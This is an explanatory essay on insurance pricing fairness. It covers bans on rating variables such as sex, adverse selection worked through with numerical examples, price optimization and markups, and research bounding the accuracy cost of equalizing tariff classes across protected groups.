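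Insurers face legal obstacles to asking customers about their race in some places, and many customers may not want to answer. A trusted third party could instead hold the data on race, match it with prices and claims sent by the insurer, and return only the results for each group. Xin and colleagues point to work by the British government on such arrangements. In states such as North Carolina, the third party could take race from voter records, although these omit everyone who is not registered.

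With these data, a regulator could calculate the price gap under every proposed list of permitted variables and test for proxy effects using claims as well as prices. Insurers and their critics could then see how much of their disagreement is about the facts rather than about which variables to permit. Colorado's commissioner can already publish the information that insurers submit under the 2021 law, if it is aggregated or de-identified.

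## What restricting variables costs, and who pays

A regulator that finds an unacceptable price gap can ban the variable behind it. Suppose 60 of an insurer's 100 customers have expected claims of €300 a year and the other 40 have expected claims of €500. If the insurer loses the only variable that separates them, it must charge everyone €380 to cover claims. Each low-cost customer then pays €80 more than their expected claims and each high-cost customer pays €120 less, for a total cross-subsidy of €4,800 a year.

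### When low-cost customers leave

If everyone stays, the ban moves money between customers without wasting any. Waste begins when low-cost customers give up cover that they would have bought at €300. Suppose a quarter of them would pay at most €370 for insurance and the rest would pay up to €450. At €380 the first 15 leave, and the break-even price becomes

(45 × 300 + 40 × 500) / 85 ≈ €394

The others stay, so the price settles there. The 15 who left would each have paid up to €370 for cover that costs €300 to provide, so together they lose €1,050 of value. The high-cost customers save about €4,240 compared with paying €500 each. The ban therefore destroys about 25 cents of value for every euro it transfers to them.

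The price might not settle at €394. Suppose a second quarter of the low-cost customers would pay at most €390, and the remaining half at most €410. The second quarter then leaves at that price, which raises the break-even price to €414, and the remaining half leaves too. The high-cost customers then pay €500, as they did before the ban, and all 60 low-cost customers are uninsured. The two outcomes differ only in how much low-cost customers value insurance, which claims records do not show.

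This kind of spiral is most likely when cover is voluntary and customers know they are paying well above their own risk. Drivers who must buy liability insurance can leave only by giving up driving or breaking the law, although they can still drop optional cover for damage to their own cars. Even when cover is compulsory, insurers can compete for the customers who are cheapest to insure, for example through advertising. Risk equalization, as in Irish health insurance, gives them less reason to do so. Neither measure removes the €80 surcharge, and compulsory cover makes it harder to avoid.

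Adverse selection can also occur without a ban. Huang's *When algorithms set your premium* describes research presented by Benjamin Keys of the Wharton School on insurers in wildfire zones. The more sophisticated companies pick out the safest homes, which leaves their competitors with riskier ones.

Zhang and colleagues limit price differences within a risk class. These limits cause only small transfers between members if the classes are narrow, because members then have similar expected claims. Those with lower expected claims therefore have less reason to leave.

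### How much accuracy insurers lose

Boonen and colleagues compared pricing models on two French motor datasets, with sex as the protected attribute. The larger dataset contains 100,000 liability policies, for which they predicted property damage claims. The table shows their results with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. The error is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual claims.

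| Model | Error | Women's average price divided by men's |
|---|---|---|
| Sex used | €459.10 | 0.74 |
| Sex left out | €462.37 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination-free price | €461.30 | 0.88 |
| Other variables adjusted for sex | €465.78 | 0.95 |
| Combined model | €462.71 | 0.94 |

Leaving out sex increased the error by only 0.7%. That percentage makes the effect look smaller than it is, because most of the error is luck that no model could predict. If the prices that use sex equal true expected claims, the unaware prices typically miss them by

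√(462.37² − 459.10²) ≈ €55

Even this figure is rough. In theory, the unaware price should predict claims at least as well as any other price that ignores a customer's sex, but the discrimination-free price has a lower error in the table. Estimation noise must therefore be large enough to hide real differences between some of the models.

The EU's ban on pricing by sex would probably rule out the two models with the most equal averages. The fourth model in the table subtracts from each rating factor the average for the customer's own sex. Boonen and colleagues say that the final prices do not use sex, but by their formula an insurer would need to know a new customer's sex to make this adjustment. A man and a woman with identical cars and records could then get different quotes. The combined model uses the same adjustment.

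Boonen and colleagues define conditional demographic parity but report only the unconditional ratio, so their results do not show how much accuracy an insurer would lose by equalizing prices between, for example, men and women with the same claims history. The loss would probably be smaller if the permitted variables accounted for most of the price gap between the two groups.

They also examined which customers a fairer tariff might attract. For each policyholder, they divided the unaware price by the fairer price, then compared the actual claims of customers with high and low ratios. Customers with high ratios would save money under the fairer tariff, so it would tend to attract them. With generalized linear models, the standard regression models in insurance, these customers tended to have lower claims. With XGBoost they tended to have higher claims, even though XGBoost generally predicted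 claims more accurately. No customers switched tariffs, so these results are only predictions about selection.

### From expected claims to market prices

These models predict claims, but customers pay a market price that may also depend on how readily they would switch insurers. Setting premiums partly by customers' expected response to price is called price optimization. In a standard economic model, a company with some market power maximizes profit by charging

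price = expected claims × e / (e − 1)

where e is the percentage of customers it loses when it raises the price by 1%. Suppose men and women both have expected claims of €300, but e is 4 for men and 3 for women. The insurer charges men €400 and women €450. Its cost model treats the sexes identically, so an auditor who tests only that model will miss the €50 gap.

*Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (Huang and Shimao, 2026) models the whole pricing process, including demand and price optimization. According to Actuaries Institute slides on this research (2024), the researchers took claims from 100,000 French motor policies, simulated customers using demand estimates from other studies, and calculated the most profitable price for each customer. Women paid lower prices on average but higher markups (the amount by which the price exceeds expected claims). Fairness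 rules for the cost model narrowed the price gap between men and women but widened the markup gap.

A rule requiring equal average prices closed the price gap between groups but made the gap in profit per customer very large. If it costs €300 to insure a woman and €400 to insure a man, and both pay €450, the insurer earns €150 from each woman and €50 from each man. A supporter of the actuarial view would object to that difference even though the prices are equal.

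According to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, Huang also found that reducing predictive accuracy by less than 1% can cut an insurer's profit by 3% to more than 4%. One likely reason is that overcharged customers leave while undercharged ones stay. The average effect on consumers looked small, but some gained while others lost. The 0.7% increase in error from leaving out sex is of similar size, so banning its use could matter to insurers more than the accuracy figures suggest.

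Some regulators restrict price optimization itself. Huang reports in *The Price of Loyalty* that about 20 US states have banned it in personal insurance since 2015. In 2022 the UK's financial regulator banned insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones for equivalent cover. Supporters of these bans argue that older and poorer customers are less likely to shop around and so pay more without being riskier. In other industries, a defence of charging people what they are willing to pay is that it can bring in customers who could not otherwise afford the product. Huang considers this defence weaker in insurance, since many people have to buy it anyway.

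In simulations, the effect of a ban on price optimization depends on competition. With a single seller, the ban reduced both profit and consumer welfare, possibly because the seller stopped giving discounts to customers who would otherwise go without cover. In a competitive market, the ban could benefit both men and women. The competitive result is more relevant to motor insurance, which usually has many sellers, but an insurer still has some of a single seller's power over customers who never compare quotes.

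Regulators could also tax unfair pricing instead of banning variables. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) simulated a health insurance market in which a learning algorithm set the tax policy. Social welfare was about 11% higher than under unregulated competition. Part of the gain came from higher total profits, because the policy led firms into what the paper calls "tacit cooperation". A regulator would need to check that customers also benefited before adopting such a tax.

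### How alike price classes can be

Everyone in a tariff class pays the same price. If a class consists mostly of one ethnic group, its price affects that group most, so a regulator might want every class to have a similar mix of groups. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) calculate in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* how similar the mixes can be while every customer still pays a price exactly equal to their expected claims.

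They measure the differences between classes with

Γ = 2 × Σ (share of customers in class c) × Σ (share of group d in class c − share of group d overall)²

The sums run over classes and groups, and Γ is zero if every class has the same mix of groups. In the example with €300 and €500 customers, suppose two groups are equally large, and 80% of group A and 40% of group B are low-cost. Group A then makes up two thirds of the low-cost class and one quarter of the high-cost class, which gives Γ ≈ 0.167.

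Among tariffs that charge everyone exactly the right price, Γ is lowest when there is one class for each level of expected claims. This is because merging classes never increases Γ, but merging customers with different expected claims makes some prices wrong. The minimum is zero only if expected claims have the same distribution in every group.

A regulator that demands a lower Γ must accept some error. If the same population determines both the error and the group shares, Hansen and colleagues prove that

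mean squared error ≥ (δ² / 4) × (threshold − Γ)

where δ is the smallest difference between two levels of expected claims. In the example δ is €200. Putting everyone in one class reduces Γ to zero, so the formula implies a typical error of at least €41. The actual typical error is €98. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, and the true cost can be much higher.

The exact tariff already satisfies conditional demographic parity if expected claims are the permitted variable, so meeting that criterion doesn't reduce accuracy in that case. Accuracy falls when the insurer goes further and makes the mix of groups alike across classes, which moves the tariff towards unconditional parity.

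Hansen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented motor portfolio. Expected claims take eight values from 88 to 116, in steps of 4. The three protected groups are equally large and have average expected claims of 98.00, 100.76 and 105.72. The table shows the effect of merging neighbouring levels. Its last two columns show how far the average premiums of groups 1 and 3 are above or below their average expected claims.

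| Classes | Γ | Mean squared error | Group 1 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.116 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.107 | 3.97 | +0.20 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 0.094 | 8.43 | +0.47 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 19.05 | +1.07 | −1.12 |

Going from eight classes to two reduces Γ by less than half but raises the typical error to more than 4. The guaranteed minimum squared error at that Γ is only about 0.2. Hansen and colleagues chose these merges for illustration, so a different grouping might achieve the same Γ with less error.

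The insurer can try to correct the averages by adding surcharges to some classes and giving rebates of the same total to others. With four classes, it can make each group's average premium equal its average expected claims, and the squared error rises only from 3.97 to 4.20. With two classes this is impossible, because matching groups 1 and 2 would require a price difference of 23, while matching groups 2 and 3 would require about 19. If the insurer makes the differences between groups as small as it can, the squared error rises from 19.05 to 26.72.

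Hansen and colleagues also prove that the cost of such a correction can be arbitrarily high even if Γ stays the same. A regulator therefore cannot judge the cost of a restriction from Γ alone. The model takes expected claims as given, so it does not help a regulator decide which variables should count in calculating them.

### Gains and losses inside each group

When everyone in the first example pays €380, group A pays on average €40 more than its expected claims and group B pays €40 less. If the regulator imposed the ban to help group B, the 40% of that group who are low-cost customers would still each pay €80 more. The 20% of group A who are high-cost customers would each save €120.

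The same thing happens in the motor portfolio with two classes, where the figures imply prices of about 94.5 and 109.1. Group 3 gains on average, but 43% of its members pay more than their expected claims. For instance, a member with expected claims of 104 pays about 5 more than that because she shares a class with people whose expected claims are as high as 116. Group 1 loses on average, but 40% of its members pay less than their expected claims.

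Age produced a similar split in the real data that Boonen and colleagues used. In the larger dataset, young women paid more and young men paid less under most of the models designed to be fairer than under the model that used sex. In the smaller dataset, of 17,001 policies, the transfer was mainly from younger to older customers of the same sex. A regulator that looked only at average prices for men and women would miss this transfer between age groups.

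*Premium Justice* defends risk-based prices on egalitarian grounds, arguing that they share the benefit of insurance more equally between high-risk and low-risk buyers. Suppose a low-cost customer would pay up to €450 for cover and a high-cost customer up to €600. At risk-based prices of €300 and €500, they gain €150 and €100. If both pay the same price of €394, they gain €56 and €206. A supporter of the ban could reply that equal gains are the wrong goal if high-cost customers are poorer or did not choose their risk.

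### What would show whether a restriction is worth its cost

The comparison of models with and without sex simulates the EU ban using old insurance records. It does not measure what happened after December 2012, when customers could change their cover and insurers could give other variables more weight. To measure that, researchers would need individual contracts and claims from before and after the ban. They could compare EU countries with places where motor insurers may still use sex, such as Ontario and Australia, but would have to account for other changes in the same years, including the spread of telematics.

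For any restriction, the most useful evidence would show:

- how many low-cost customers dropped their insurance, bought less cover or drove uninsured
- how premiums changed relative to expected claims for low-cost and high-cost members of each protected group
- whether markups rose and which other variables gained weight in the tariff
- whether people took more risks once doing so no longer raised their premiums

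The last question matters only for variables that people can influence. Keys pointed out at the Wharton workshop that risk-based home insurance prices discourage building in dangerous places. Banning pricing by wildfire risk would weaken that effect, whereas banning pricing by sex would have no comparable effect on behavior.

With this evidence, a regulator could estimate how much value a ban destroys for each euro it transfers, which was 25 cents in the first example. Data cannot determine how large a loss is acceptable, but the regulator could set a limit before seeing the results. It could also say in advance whom the ban should help. If many of those people then paid more or lost their cover, the ban would have failed in its purpose.

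According to Huang, Philip Barlow of the District of Columbia's insurance department said his office had wanted to ban credit scores but became more conflicted after obtaining insurers' claims data and finding that premiums matched the claims. Barlow still considered it a problem that insurers could show their models worked statistically but could not always give a rational explanation.
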